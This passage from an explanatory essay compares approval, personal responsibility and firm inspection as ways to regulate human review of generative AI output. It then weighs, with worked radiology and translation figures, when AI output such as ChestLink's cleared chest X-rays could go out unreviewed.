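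| Hold the person responsible | The duty to check remains, but the person may not know what has changed | The person has a reason to be careful but no extra time |
| Inspect the firm's process | The firm can retest each version | Inspectors can compare the workload with the time allowed |

Approval is most useful where the task is narrow and errors can cause serious harm, as in detecting cancer. It works badly for a general chatbot, because the chatbot has no single intended use and its developer may update it without telling the firms that use it.

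Personal responsibility covers any tool, including one that a prosecutor or junior lawyer uses without permission. But it puts the burden on someone who may not control the workload. Suppose a radiologist has 400 minutes a day to review 100 draft reports, or four minutes each. If the employer raises the number to 150, each report gets two minutes and 40 seconds, but the signature on it looks the same.

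An inspector who sees the whole process could notice that change, so inspecting the firm is the most promising of the three models for generative AI. But inspectors can also end up just collecting policies and sign-off sheets. To show that oversight works, a firm needs to keep the AI's draft, the final text and a record of which version of the tool it used, and have someone independent recheck a random sample. Comparing errors in the drafts with those in the final texts shows how many the reviewers removed. The edit history alone is not enough, because it doesn't show the errors that everyone missed.

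None of the rules described here clearly requires that comparison for everyday work in any of the four professions. Regulators can usually establish that someone was supposed to review the output, and often that someone signed it, but not how much safer the review made the output.

### Should any work go out unreviewed?

Some AI output is already used without human review. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European CE mark for ChestLink, software that can report healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. Many companies also publish machine translations that nobody has checked.

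One argument for letting AI work without human review is that it saves time. If a hospital takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year and software clears 20,000 of them as normal, radiologists would save about 667 hours at two minutes per X-ray. They could spend that time on patients who are more likely to be ill. Review can also make results worse when the reviewer is less accurate than the AI and often overrules it. Where people can't afford a professional, requiring one may leave them with no help, as with small debts or hospital instructions that nobody translates.

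The first argument against letting software clear X-rays without a radiologist is that it is hard to prove serious errors are rare. If experts recheck 300 of the cleared X-rays and find no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 patients a year if the software clears 20,000 X-rays. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would have to check about 3,000 and find no mistakes. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours, which is worthwhile if the hospital does it once a year. If the software changed every month and each version needed the same test, the checks would take 1,200 hours a year, almost twice the time saved.

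Unreviewed software can also repeat one mistake in thousands of cases before anybody notices, whereas a careless radiologist affects only their own patients. A reviewer may spot problems outside the tool's task, such as an X-ray filed under the wrong patient's name. If nobody reads the output, the people who could step in when the tool fails get less practice.

Skipping review is therefore easiest to justify where the software seldom changes, the volume is large enough to measure errors, and someone else is likely to catch a mistake before it does lasting harm. A reminder letter about an unpaid invoice comes close to meeting these conditions, because a recipient who doesn't owe the money can object. A machine translation of medication instructions doesn't meet the last one, because the family at home may simply follow it.
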